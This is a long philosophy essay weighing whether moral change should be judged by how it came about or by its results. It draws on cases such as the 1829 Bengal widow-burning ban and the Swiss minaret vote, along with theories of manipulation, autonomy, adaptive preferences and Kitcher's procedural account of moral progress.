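# Judging moral change by how it came about or by what it achieved

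## The two criteria and what they are meant to judge

People judge a moral change by how it came about and by what it achieved, and the two judgments can conflict. In 1829 the British government of Bengal outlawed the burning of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres. The population had no vote on the ban, but almost nobody today would undo it. In 2009 Swiss voters approved a ban on new minarets in a free referendum, and critics in Switzerland and abroad have condemned it ever since as discrimination against Muslims. Someone who looks only at how a change came about should prefer the Swiss ban to the Bengal one, and someone who looks only at results should prefer the reverse. Few people are comfortable with either rule after considering both cases.

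### Definitions

A moral change is a lasting shift in the moral beliefs, values or norms of a person or a society. It can be for better or worse, so a country that comes to tolerate torture has undergone moral change, as has one that gives torture up. Moral progress is moral change for the better. The philosopher Federico Bina likewise distinguishes the two: historians and psychologists can describe a moral change without approving of it, but to call it progress is to judge it favourably.

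That verdict is comparative. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, treats a claim of progress as a claim that things are better than they were, which is compatible with their still being bad. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell narrow the claim further, holding that to call the decline of slavery progress is to make a local judgment. It leaves open whether the world as a whole has improved, since something else may have got worse, and it requires no picture of a perfect society as an end point.

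On the process criterion, a moral change is acceptable if it came about in the right way, whatever its content. This usually means that people reached their new view freely, with good information and without manipulation. On the outcome criterion, a moral change is acceptable if the resulting values or practices are better, however they came about. The two criteria are compatible if each is only a sufficient condition, because a change could then be acceptable on either ground. They conflict because people who hold one of them normally treat it as a necessary condition too. A defender of the process criterion thinks a wrongly produced change is unacceptable even when it is an improvement, and a defender of the outcome criterion thinks a change for the worse is unacceptable even when it came about in the right way.

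The outcome criterion cannot be applied without a measure of better and worse. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, call this measure an evaluative base, and they allow that it may be one society's moral tradition, an overlap among several traditions, or a theory with universal claims, such as human rights. They quote a list by the philosopher Dale Jamieson that includes the abolition of war and slavery, the reduction of poverty, and respect for animals and nature. Jamieson concedes that he would have trouble defending the list against the charge of ethnocentrism. Even an agreed list would leave hard cases. Musschenga and Meynen imagine a Latin American government that moves a people out of the Amazon forest to mine gold or drill for oil. The country grows richer, but a unique way of life disappears, and there may be no common scale for comparing the gain with the loss.

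This difficulty is limited, because claims of progress need only a partial ranking of states of affairs, as Jamieson (2002) points out in *Is There Progress in Morality?*. One can know that a society is better without slavery than with it without knowing how to rank medieval Florence against modern Singapore.

The process criterion appeals to people partly because they worry about the measure. If one could approve of a change by checking only how people arrived at it, one would not have to defend a contested list of goods or tell other societies that they lack them. Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, thinks the criterion does not avoid this problem, because some societies will fall short of any standard, including a standard for how change should happen. That seems right, since "free" and "informed" are evaluative words too, and people who disagree about chastity or honour will often disagree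 about what counts as a free choice.

### Four combinations

Crossing the two criteria gives four kinds of case.

| | Better outcome | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good process** | British consumers give up slave-grown sugar in the 1790s after abolitionists tell them how planters produce it | Swiss voters ban new minarets in 2009 |
| **Bad process** | The British government of Bengal bans widow burning by decree in 1829 | Nazi schools train German children in racial hatred |

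Both criteria give the same answer about the sugar campaign and the Nazi schools, so no theory is needed to judge them. The schools fit a general pattern Bina describes, in which authoritarian efforts at ideological control often leave people with less freedom of decision and lower well-being. A theory is needed for the Swiss vote and the Bengal decree, where the criteria give different answers.

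The ratings in the table are rough, and the sugar campaign shows why. After Parliament rejected an abolition bill in 1791, campaigners linked the sugar on English tables to the suffering of the people who grew it, and at least 300,000 people stopped buying it, according to Jamieson's account as summarised by Musschenga and Meynen. The process was close to ideal for the consumers, who learned a fact and acted on it, but the planters were put under economic pressure. Anyone judging the process therefore has to specify whose change they are judging. The Swiss vote's "good" is also rough, because it is based on a free ballot and an honest count, without a full test of whether voters were well informed.

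### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about such cases often go wrong because the parties are answering different questions:

- Was the change an improvement?
- Was it permissible to bring it about in that way?
- Should people now accept its result?

The two criteria can lead to different judgments of the same case. The philosopher Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines a man called Geert who sincerely renounces his past racist views and actions because someone has secretly tampered with his brain. *The Concept of Moral Progress* (Albersmeier 2022) examines the case at length for a different purpose. Geert's new attitudes are better than his old ones, and the people he used to mistreat are better off, but whoever altered his brain did him a serious wrong. If Geert finds out, he should still keep his new views, and it would be perverse to offer him a second operation to restore the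 old ones. He does have a complaint against the person who did this to him. He also has reason to re-examine his new views, since he never weighed the reasons for them, and if he does, he will find that the case against racism is as good as it ever was.

To "accept" something can mean to endorse it or only to obey it. If Geert keeps his new views, he endorses them. A voter on the losing side of a referendum may obey the result while still thinking it wrong and campaigning for its repeal.

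The most dangerous mistake is to infer that a morally better society may use force against a worse one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, Enlightenment writers ranked civilisations by how far they had instituted freedom, and Europeans used that ranking to rationalise colonialism. Sauer wants to keep judging some societies' practices better than others' while rejecting that inference. He observes that adults correctly think seven-year-olds read worse than they do, but don't invade primary schools to speed up the children's progress. Likewise, judging one society's practices better than another's doesn't by itself justify violence by the first against the second.

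This separation matters for reading Sauer's defence of judging by results. He argues that a person who has stopped taking crystal meth is in a better state, even if coercion or involuntary confinement brought the change about. This is a plausible claim about improvement, but it doesn't justify locking people up. Sauer resists intervention largely on practical grounds, arguing that moral interventions tend to begin with good intentions and end at gunpoint. That objection wouldn't apply to an intervention that worked well and hurt nobody, so anyone who still thinks such an intervention wrong will need something closer to the process criterion to explain why.

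### Stopping conduct and changing values

Musschenga and Meynen divide morality into four components: the code of values and rules that people believe in, the motives and emotions they act from, their behaviour, and the institutions of the group. A ban enforced by police acts directly on behaviour and institutions but can leave beliefs and motives unchanged.

The roughly fiftyfold fall in European homicide rates over the past five and a half centuries illustrates the gap. Norbert Elias and Steven Pinker attribute the fall mainly to states that claimed a monopoly on violence and markets that rewarded people for dealing peacefully with strangers. Buchanan and Powell point out that a person who refrains from murder only because he fears the gallows exercises no moral capacity. They also think many people have since internalised the rule against killing and extended it to outsiders. If this history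 is right, force and self-interest changed people's conduct before their convictions changed.

Stopping harmful conduct and changing what people value call for different justifications. When police officers pull an attacker off his victim, the victim's claim to safety justifies the force, and nobody thinks they should have waited for the attacker to come round through free and informed reflection. To require his agreement would be to give him a veto over someone else's life. When the aim is to change what the attacker values, the main objection to force concerns what it does to him. It goes round his own judgment, and without that judgment it is hard to see in what sense the new values are his. (There is a practical objection too, which is that threats produce obedience much more readily than conviction.)

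A person can therefore consistently hold that values should change only through free and informed reflection and that governments may use force to stop killings. Force used against conduct must still meet standards, such as proportionality and the enforcer's authority to use it, but the attacker does not have to freely change their values first. The right to stop a killing by force also does not give a government the right to indoctrinate the killer.

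The distinction is less clear in practice than in theory. Some conduct, such as worship or religious dress, expresses what people value so directly that banning it attacks the value. New conduct also often brings new values with it. Michele Moody-Adams, whom Albersmeier quotes, sees this as the best reason for optimism about moral progress. She thinks incentives can draw people into better practices before they understand why the practices are better, and their beliefs may change afterwards. A government that knows this may ban a practice partly to change minds, and it then has to justify changing both people's conduct and their values.

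### Whether an accidental improvement is progress

Philosophers also disagree about whether a change must have a particular kind of cause to count as progress. On Jamieson's "naïve conception", which has no such requirement, moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. Musschenga and Meynen treat the clause about right acts as a test for progress rather than part of its definition, which leaves only the comparison of states. They then add the condition that the later state must be causally linked to the earlier one. In their view, an architect who alters a plan at random and happens to improve it has not made progress in designing the house.

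Buchanan and Powell look for a more specific cause in people's moral capacities, meaning their ability to form moral concepts, follow moral arguments and act from moral motives. In the fullest sense of the term, a change is moral progress only if it improves these capacities or comes about through their use. If deadly infections had declined because a natural change in the environment wiped out the germs, the world would be better, but it would be odd to call this moral progress. The Emperor Caracalla's edict of 212, which gave Roman citizenship to free adult men throughout Rome's territories, is a less clear case, because some historians suspect that he wanted more taxpayers and soldiers or hoped to calm unrest. Buchanan and Powell also recognise a weaker sense of moral progress that includes self-interested improvements like Caracalla's, and they don't claim that either sense is the only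 correct one. But they reject a sense so weak that the natural disappearance of germs would qualify.

Bina reports Sauer's objection that Buchanan and Powell give no reason for privileging moral causes beyond finding them important. Bina also quotes Philip Kitcher, who accepts accidental progress outright. Kitcher imagines a small, poor country that turns out to be the only source of a substance that new technology has put in demand worldwide. Its citizens become much richer and can do far more with their lives, though nobody planned it. Kitcher suspects that most past progress was blind or accidental, and he thinks that recognising this may help people to do better deliberately. Bina takes a middle position, on which a lucky change can count as progress if it increases people's agency, partly because they can then bring about further improvements deliberately.

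Albersmeier gives the kind of reason that Sauer finds missing in Buchanan and Powell. She describes a virus that makes an entire society lactose-intolerant just as plant milk becomes easy to get. The dairy industry collapses, the cows' suffering ends, and nobody notices that anything moral was at stake. If this were moral progress, she argues, the term would cover any accumulation of morally welcome events, including those that owe nothing to moral thought. She therefore requires that people's moral views change along with their practices. She does not require conscious effort, and she has a good argument for this. If effort were necessary, people who accepted the abolitionists' case on first hearing would have made no moral progress, while stubborn people who gave way only after long argument would have made some.

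Part of this is a disagreement over a word, since all sides can agree that the cows are better off. But a requirement about causes is easy to mistake for the process criterion, and the two lead to different judgments. Geert's moral views did change, so Albersmeier sees no need to deny that he has made progress, although someone grossly manipulated him. Wilkinson (2025), in *On Progress*, separates what makes a change good from what causes it. Among the causes, he distinguishes actions with moral aims from actions with other aims, and intended results from unintended ones. These distinctions don't settle whether the people whose values changed had a fair chance to think and refuse. A reformer who lies to people for their own good may have good moral motives and may even improve their values, but the change still fails the process criterion.

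## What makes a change of values free, informed and unmanipulated

A change of values meets the process criterion only if the person had a fair chance to think about it and refuse it. That depends partly on what other people did to her and partly on what she was able to do herself.

### Four ways of influencing someone

McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, borrows a definition of rational persuasion from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. One person rationally persuades another to adopt an attitude if she does so only by giving him reasons for it, he adopts it because he recognises those reasons, and she intends all of this. On the usual view, this is acceptable because the listener uses his own judgment and can reject the reasons if he finds them weak.

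McKenna finds it harder than it looks to say what counts as giving reasons. A viewer who turns against factory farming because of a film showing conditions on a farm has responded to reasons, even if the film has almost no narration and states no argument. A historian can make only true statements in a neutral tone and still mislead people by leaving out whatever counts against his hero, so a dry delivery doesn't guarantee that the audience's change of view was well informed.

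Coercion gets people to act by force or threat. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if he refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make him better off if he agrees. Telling them apart requires a baseline, Robert Nozick's term for the hypothetical situation against which we measure "worse" and "better". *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes coercion as constraining a person's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants. The standard objection to coercion is also that it takes away options.

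Indoctrination acts on people's opinions, whereas a threat can leave them unchanged. It is teaching that leaves the pupil unable to question what she was taught. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) reports the intuition that her "programmers" would then in effect govern her. The objection is that she has lost an ability, so it applies even when the doctrine is true.

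Manipulation is harder to define. Roughly, it works by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in a person's reasoning. Joseph Raz says that, unlike coercion, it leaves a person's options unchanged and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports that most proposed definitions treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and that each has trouble with ordinary cases. Defining it as pressure leaves out Iago, who tricks Othello without nagging him, and defining it as trickery leaves out a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. Counting every non-rational influence would include dressing up for a job interview. Massimo Renzo proposes that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons. Shlomo Cohen thinks that no set of necessary and sufficient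 conditions will work, and that influences only resemble the clear cases more or less closely. Renzo's definition is more useful for judging changes of values because it identifies what the target loses, but Cohen is probably right that the boundary is blurred.

### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a person's vulnerabilities to steer her decisions, and she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. They argue that people can allow for influences they know about. A customer who notices that a car salesman is playing on his pride can discount the flattery. On this view, an open guilt trip isn't successful manipulation. Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed.

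Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, thinks the view that manipulation must be hidden gets clear cases wrong. In one, from Anne Barnhill, a father tries to make his daughter feel guilty about visiting New York by telling her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She can see what he is doing, and she cancels the trip. In another, from Moti Gorin, someone competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of her and offers her alcohol, openly wanting her to relapse, and she does. Klenk also objects that, on this view, an attempt would no longer count as manipulation if the target noticed it. Whether the salesman manipulated his customer would then depend on how alert the customer was, and people who could have seen through a trick might seem to share the blame for it.

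Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether his method reveals to her any reasons for it. He used to call this "careless" influence, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word made people think of lazy manipulators rather than scheming ones, so he now speaks of indifference. The definition is broad enough to cover parents who get small children to behave by whatever works. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition.

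His counterexamples are convincing, but Susser and colleagues are right that secrecy matters because knowing about an influence usually helps people correct for it. The daughter and the recovering alcoholic know about the influences on them and give in anyway, so the fault in the process must be how hard it was for them to resist.

Manipulation can also do more or less damage to a person's control over her life. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock distinguish the claim that manipulation often undermines autonomy from the stronger claim that it always does. The stronger claim has plausible exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided, after proper thought, to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. An honest method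 would have been better, but the friend was defending a choice the woman had made for herself.

### Directing the change and being able to stop it

As part of an argument about AI, the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann proposes that a change of values is legitimate to the degree that the person directs it himself and can slow, stop or redirect it while it is under way. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions, and applies it only to how a change came about. She leaves out the result because when someone's values change, so do the standards by which he would judge the change, and it is unclear which standards should decide whether he has improved.

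Her three examples all end with someone loving jazz, so the merits of the new value don't affect the comparison. Daniel finds jazz dull but suspects he is missing something. He listens closely and goes to more concerts for several weeks, and eventually comes to love it. He could have given up at any point. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive substances to make its members love it. She may have gone to the first meetings freely, but the cult's methods exploit her psychology and leave her little power to stop the change. Ammann counts Daniel's change as legitimate and Elsa's as illegitimate.

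Finley has no view of jazz until a recommender system, the software that selects what an online platform shows each user, starts showing videos about it. A few weeks later Finley is going to jazz concerts and reading books about it. Nobody forced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to discover anything either. The company's commercial interests shape what the software shows, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to step back and reconsider. Ammann places the case between Daniel's and Elsa's. It would be closer to Daniel's if Finley understood why the videos kept coming and could easily turn them off, and closer to Elsa's if Finley had tried to cut down and failed.

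One objection is that some worthwhile changes cannot be stopped halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to halt. If the person endorses the change now and would still endorse it with fuller knowledge, being unable to stop does not seem a serious fault. Ammann finds this somewhat persuasive, but she distrusts appeals to what a better-informed self would endorse, because there may be no single such self and nobody knows what it would accept. She also accepts that her view would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button worked through a process that was legitimate for each person.

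The bridge does require an amendment, though. Someone who knowingly gives up the option of stopping, as a patient does before an operation, has directed the process when it mattered. Elsa never made that choice about the cult's methods.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that people have preferences about how their own preferences form. Someone may be glad to acquire a taste by learning but object to acquiring the same taste through an addiction that somebody else induced. Franklin and colleagues also question defining a person's true preferences as those she would have with full information, no pressure and enough time to think. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and a definition based on calm reflection imposes a preference on them that they may not share.

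### Reasoning toward values one does not yet hold

If Daniel doesn't value jazz, it is hard to see what reason he has to spend weeks acquiring the taste. The effort looks pointless by his old standards, and he doesn't have the new ones yet. L. A. Paul, who writes about transformative experiences, thinks ordinary rational choice doesn't work in such cases.

Agnes Callard thinks that people can reason their way across the gap. She calls this aspiration, which means working toward a value that one does not yet fully grasp. Aspirants act on what she calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial and indirect sense of some good that they expect to understand better later. Daniel's reasons might be that he trusts his friend's taste, that one solo held his attention, and that he suspects his boredom is a failing in him rather than in the music. These are weak reasons for loving jazz but decent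 ones for listening to more of it. As he listens, he may hear more in the music and so gain a fuller reason to go on, and if he doesn't, he can stop.

On Callard's account, an informed change of values can't require people to understand a value fully before they adopt it, because then nobody could freely come to love jazz, or to care about animals whose suffering had never interested them. But the account is easy to abuse. A recruiter for Elsa's cult could tell her that her doubts only prove she hasn't understood yet, which is close to what Daniel tells himself. The difference is that if Daniel never comes to value jazz, he can conclude that it isn't for him, whereas if Elsa concludes the same about the cult, the recruiter will treat it as more evidence of her immaturity.

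### History and the present structure of the will

Unlike Ammann's test, Harry Frankfurt's theory of autonomy doesn't require knowing how a person's values formed. Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires about which first-order desires to act on. In his theory, a person governs herself when she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. Only the structure of her will at the time matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on a strict version of this view an addict who has no objection to his addiction acts autonomously, no matter where his endorsement came from.

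Alfred Mele challenges the claim about origins with the following case. Ann is a philosopher devoted to her work. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things, so their dean has brainwashers implant Ann's values in Beth overnight, without her knowledge. Beth wakes up devoted to her work, reflects on her new priorities and endorses them wholeheartedly. Her will now has the same structure as Ann's, so Frankfurt's theory implies that the two women are equally autonomous. Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous in living by these values.

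Historical theories explain the difference by how each woman acquired her values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Mele requires that a person be able to reflect critically on her desires and change them as a result. John Christman's condition is that she would not reject a desire if she reflected, in a minimally rational way, on how she acquired it.

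The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes a regress in Frankfurt's approach. Manipulation or oppression can taint a person's endorsements as easily as her desires. If a higher endorsement is needed to validate the tainted one, that higher endorsement must be checked too, and so on. Looking at history also helps here, because a condition on how an endorsement came about would stop the regress.

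Thorough manipulators can defeat Christman's condition as it stands. Suppose that Beth finds out what the dean did and is grateful. She doesn't reject her new values, but she is judging them by the priorities of Ann's that the dean implanted in her. The obvious repair is to require that her reflection be free of distorting influences, and historical theorists do add such conditions. But they must then explain which influences distort reflection, which is the question their theory was meant to answer.

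Frankfurt's defenders can also point out that nobody chooses her starting values. Ann owes her industry to her parents, her teachers and her temperament. If an unchosen cause disqualifies Beth, it may disqualify Ann too, and some philosophers conclude that it disqualifies everyone whose motives have causes beyond their control. A more plausible view is that the influences on Ann left her able to question her work as she went along, while Beth had no chance to question anything until the change was complete. That lack of opportunity is enough to make the overnight change illegitimate, even if Beth is entirely happy with the result. Whether she should now keep the new values is a separate question, as it was for Geert. Her present ability to examine them, which Frankfurt's critics and defenders can both recognise, seems to matter a good deal to the answer.

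### Children

Parents teach a three-year-old to share without asking her consent, and they rely on praise, bribes, stories and tone of voice long before they can rely on reasons. If an acceptable change of values always required free and informed reflection, nearly everyone's first values would be unacceptable, including those that adults later use to assess their own upbringing. Ammann recognises this difficulty and says her account needs further testing on parenting and education.

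The usual reply is that small children have little judgment for anyone to bypass. Their lack of autonomy makes paternalism toward them appropriate, and as Klenk notes, parents use means other than reasoning because children do not yet grasp reasons well enough. This is true, but it would also excuse parents who raise a child to despise her neighbours, since her judgment is undeveloped too.

The fact that somebody has to shape the child one way or another doesn't justify every deliberate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the same argument about nudges, which are small changes in how people present choices that steer others toward a particular option. Passengers on a packed subway train can't help bumping into one another, but a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing doors has still wronged him.

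A better reply is that an upbringing is acceptable so far as it develops the child's ability to question it. This turns the complaint against indoctrination into a standard for parents. If two families teach the same creed with the same bedtime stories, but one answers the child's later doubts and the other punishes them, only the second is indoctrinating its child. The standard should tighten with age, so that "because I said so" is fine for a toddler but not for a fifteen-year-old.

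This standard is not neutral about values, and neither are the words "free" and "informed". Parents in a community that prizes obedience may deny that the ability to question one's upbringing is worth having, and the only way to answer them is to argue that it is.

### Preferences fitted to narrow options

An adaptive preference is one that a person has fitted to unjustly limited options. For example, a woman in a town where no school trains women and no employer hires them might say sincerely that she has never wanted a job. Nobody has threatened, deceived or drugged her. She may endorse her preference wholeheartedly, as Frankfurt requires, and see nothing wrong with how she acquired it, as Christman requires. It is unclear whether she passes Ammann's test, because she is free to change her mind but still couldn't train or get a job in the town if she did.

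Some philosophers, including Natalie Stoljar and Marina Oshana, respond by adding a condition of substantive independence. An autonomous person must be free of external constraint in forming her desires, so the woman's preference isn't autonomous, however calmly she holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this threatens the neutrality of the concept of autonomy. Someone who joins a strict religious order freely, rationally and without manipulation has also chosen a life under other people's authority, and the condition seems to deny her autonomy because of the kind of life she chose. A relational approach avoids some of this trouble by making autonomy depend on whether the people around her have prevented her from developing the self-respect and self-trust she needs to form her own view. A nun may have both, so this approach can count her as autonomous while leaving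 open whether the woman in the town is.

Franklin and colleagues report Ben Colburn's argument that unconscious changes of preference interfere with autonomy because the person cannot correctly understand why she has the preference. The fox in Aesop's fable, who cannot reach the grapes, decides they are sour without noticing that his failure produced the opinion. An injured runner who teaches himself to enjoy swimming has also fitted his wishes to his options, but he did it deliberately and can say why. Colburn's argument suggests another test, by which the woman's preference is suspect only if she doesn't know how her options shaped it.

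The practical advantage is that reformers can test a woman's preference not to take a job without overruling her. They can talk to her about how the preference arose, and they can press schools and employers to admit women. If she still doesn't want a job, nobody has grounds for discounting what she says. The employers have still wronged her, because excluding her was unjust whether or not she minded.

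### Conditions that come in degrees

Prior consent cannot be a general requirement, since no child can meet it. Nor can full understanding of the new value, since that would rule out aspiring to values one doesn't yet fully understand. The remaining conditions are matters of degree. A change of values is more acceptable when the person has more accurate information, better understands what is influencing her, can more easily question or stop the process, and has a wider range of options while forming her preferences. A person can meet one of these conditions well and another badly. Finley can leave easily but understands little about why the videos keep coming. A pupil at a strict boarding school may know what her teachers are trying to do and have no way to leave.

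There is no obvious formula for weighing these conditions against each other, and a change can be acceptable even if it falls somewhat short on each. Deliberately disabling a person's capacity to question is harder to make up for. Elsa's cult could publish its methods and give its members excellent information about jazz, but the process would still be unacceptable as long as its techniques kept them from using that information to say no.

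## Whether the right procedure can by itself make a change progress

Some philosophers hold that a change is an improvement because of the procedure that led to it, so nobody needs a further measure of better and worse. If they are right, the process criterion and the outcome criterion are not separate tests. The two could not conflict, because the correct procedure could never produce a change for the worse.

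### Rawls's three kinds of procedure

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls distinguished three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is certain to reach it. In Rawls's example, the right way to divide a cake is equally, and the person cutting it will cut equal slices if she has to take the last one. In imperfect procedural justice, there is still an independent standard, but the procedure only tends to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant if and only if he is guilty, but even a well-run trial sometimes convicts an innocent person. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever each of them has at the end is fair.

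In *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, Lane (2023) applies the same distinction to moral progress. A perfect procedure would guarantee changes for the better, and an imperfect one would be more or less likely to produce them. In both cases, one could define "better" without mentioning the procedure. On the pure version, a change is progress solely because the right procedure produced it. The analogy with justice is inexact because a trial ends with a verdict, whereas reform of the courts can go on indefinitely.

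The pure version sounds odd, because progress normally means getting closer to something. But Lane thinks it has attractions. Reformers could use it to decide what to do without knowing the ultimate goals of morality, and it might explain why some past movements succeeded where others failed. It also fits a scientific view of the world better than the idea that history has a destination. However, it depends on the historical claim that the clear cases of past progress all roughly followed one procedure, which could turn out to be false.

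### Kitcher's ideal conversation

Lane's test case is Philip Kitcher's theory. In *A method for moral progress*, Kitcher (2022) describes moral progress as "progress from rather than progress to", meaning that people overcome a present problem instead of approaching a goal. His main examples are the abolition of chattel slavery, the expansion of opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. He studies how these changes came about, hoping to make future progress "less chancy and less bloody".

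Kitcher thinks our distant ancestors invented morality to deal with "altruism failures". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains these as situations in which members of a group don't act in ways that acknowledge one another's interests or desires. A rule about sharing food, for example, can get people to behave considerately when sympathy isn't enough. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, Kitcher rejects the "Discovery View" that moral progress consists in finding moral truths that exist independently of human minds.

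He calls his method democratic contractualism. Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists its eleven principles. Most of them can be illustrated by a country that bars women from its medical schools:

1. **Complaint.** A situation is provisionally problematic if some person or group resents the fact that the accepted morality permits it. One woman who wants to be a doctor and resents the bar is enough.
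2. **Agenda.** Nobody can investigate every complaint, so only urgent ones go forward. A complaint is urgent if well-informed representatives of every perspective in the group, disposed to sympathise with the people complaining, would rank it among those that most need attention.
3. **Conversation.** The discussion must represent the perspectives of everyone with a stake in the matter, including the women, the male doctors and the patients. Participants may consider only proposals and arguments that are consistent with the best available information, so they can't appeal to myths about women's intellects. They must also be "mutually engaged", which Lane explains as regarding one another with sympathy and as equals.
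4. **Resolution.** Opening the schools is justified if such a conversation would endorse the move from the old arrangement to the new one.
5. **Progress.** The change is progressive if people would retain it through an indefinitely long series of further justified resolutions.

Kitcher intends this method for real people, and he told Justice Everywhere that President Macron's Citizens' Convention on Climate was a good start. But the last two steps depend on what an ideal conversation would endorse, and hardly any past reform came out of such a conversation. Kellogg observes that nobody invited the suffragists to converse. He also quotes a commentator on Kitcher's book who says that much moral progress has been "a history of power". Kitcher answers that progress was slow and unsteady because people didn't use the right method. Elizabeth Anderson, another pragmatist, gives protest a much larger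 role.

Taken literally, Kitcher's test requires only that an ideal conversation would have endorsed a change, so a forced change can pass it. An ideal conversation about widow burning would have included the widows and would very probably have endorsed a ban. The Bengal decree of 1829 would then be progressive even though no such conversation took place. The test therefore doesn't show whether those who imposed the ban treated the people of Bengal properly. Lane reads Kitcher as requiring that the conversation actually produce the change, which is closer to the process criterion but makes it harder to count the abolition of slavery as progress.

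### Oppression that nobody complains about

Kitcher himself raises a difficulty that he calls false consciousness. A community may hold that some ways of life are suitable for one group and not for another, and members of the excluded group may agree. In the extreme case everybody agrees. Suppose that in the country with the closed medical schools no woman wants to be a doctor, and women and men alike think medicine is no job for a woman. Some of the women may have adaptive preferences, but Lane is interested in what a pure proceduralist can say about the society. His argument runs roughly as follows:

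1. People who could make moral progress at no serious moral cost, and don't, are doing something wrong.
2. If the procedure is the only standard, nothing is a problem until somebody complains.
3. In extreme false consciousness, nobody complains.
4. So nobody in this society does anything wrong by leaving things as they are.

Kitcher doesn't accept the conclusion. One of his principles requires societies to review such restrictions periodically, even when nobody has challenged them. Lane asks where this duty could come from. The women's attitudes have a bad origin, in a culture that taught them to defer to men, but that isn't enough to establish the duty, because people sometimes form under pressure beliefs they would also have formed freely. A bad origin could show that the women are probably mistaken only if there were a moral truth for them to be mistaken about, and a pure proceduralist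 denies that there is one apart from the procedure. Allen Buchanan's warning that excessive deference puts people at risk of moral error doesn't help either, because a risk of error also presupposes a right answer.

Lane concludes that Kitcher must either give up the duty to make progress when nobody complains or appeal to a standard outside the procedure. The second option would turn Kitcher's theory into a perfect or imperfect proceduralism. Lane thinks there are good reasons to give up the duty. He argues that people almost always need someone else to point out a moral problem.

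This would be hard to accept, but proceduralists would rarely have to accept it. Sauer points out that when someone says people in the American South thought slavery was fine, "people" can't include the slaves. A group that ignores complaints from some of its members is excluding them from the conversation, and Lane agrees that Kitcher's rules can deal with that. Kitcher could also make his first step hypothetical, like the later ones, and treat a situation as problematic if people would resent it once they were well informed. Women who learned that women elsewhere were good doctors might start to resent being barred from medical school. This wouldn't help if fully informed women still saw nothing to resent. Anyone who thinks the schools would still be wronging them is using a standard that doesn't come from the procedure.

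Lane's other objection is about why moral progress matters. Abolishing slavery matters in a way that alphabetising a bookshelf doesn't, and a pure proceduralist has to explain the difference using only the procedure. Kitcher answers that the procedure serves the need people invented morality to meet. If this need is to avoid the unpleasantness that selfish behaviour causes, it is a practical need, and it is unclear why meeting it should be *moral* progress. If it is to become more responsive to other people because that is good in itself, Kitcher has assumed a moral standard before the procedure starts. Lane quotes a related criticism from Buchanan and Powell, who think it always makes sense to ask whether coping with altruism failures is all that ultimately matters morally.

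Kitcher replies that if moral authority exists at all, it must lie in the function of morality in human life. Lane doesn't think this is what people have in mind when they try to do the right thing, but he considers it an open question whether pure proceduralism can succeed. He suggests that moral facts might resemble facts about money or marriage, which people create by collectively accepting them. The comparison seems less promising to me than to him.

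A banknote is money because people accept it as money, but slavery wasn't right even in societies that accepted it. A proceduralist can reply that those societies left the slaves out of the agreement, but she must then explain why everyone's agreement is needed.

### Progress as learning

Rahel Jaeggi works in the tradition of the Frankfurt School, whose critical theorists study society to expose domination. In *Précis*, a summary of her book *Progress and Regression*, Jaeggi (2025) argues that progress lies in how a society changes, not in what it changes to. She says that if she woke up one morning able to fly, it would be strange to call this progress in her flying, even if she had always wanted to fly, because she would have learned nothing.

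Jaeggi focuses on how societies learn to overcome what she calls second-order problems. When a drought causes a famine in a farming society, the shortage of food is a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still builds no grain stores, it also has a second-order problem, because something in its institutions or beliefs prevents it from responding. A society makes progress when it overcomes such obstacles and so becomes better at learning. It regresses when something blocks or reverses that learning. Jaeggi thinks that people come to understand what is good by understanding progress, and that they can recognise progress without a prior account of the good.

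Jaeggi avoids a fixed goal because older ideas of progress were linked to colonialism. Hegel described freedom as advancing in stages from the "Oriental despotism" of China, India and Persia to the Prussia of his own day. In this scheme, societies that differ from Europe are merely behind it, left in what Jaeggi, borrowing from Dipesh Chakrabarty, calls a "waiting room of history". If progress is a way of solving problems, different societies can progress along different paths. Jaeggi mentions that medieval Europeans brewed beer because clean drinking water was scarce, while Koreans dealt with the same problem by making soups.

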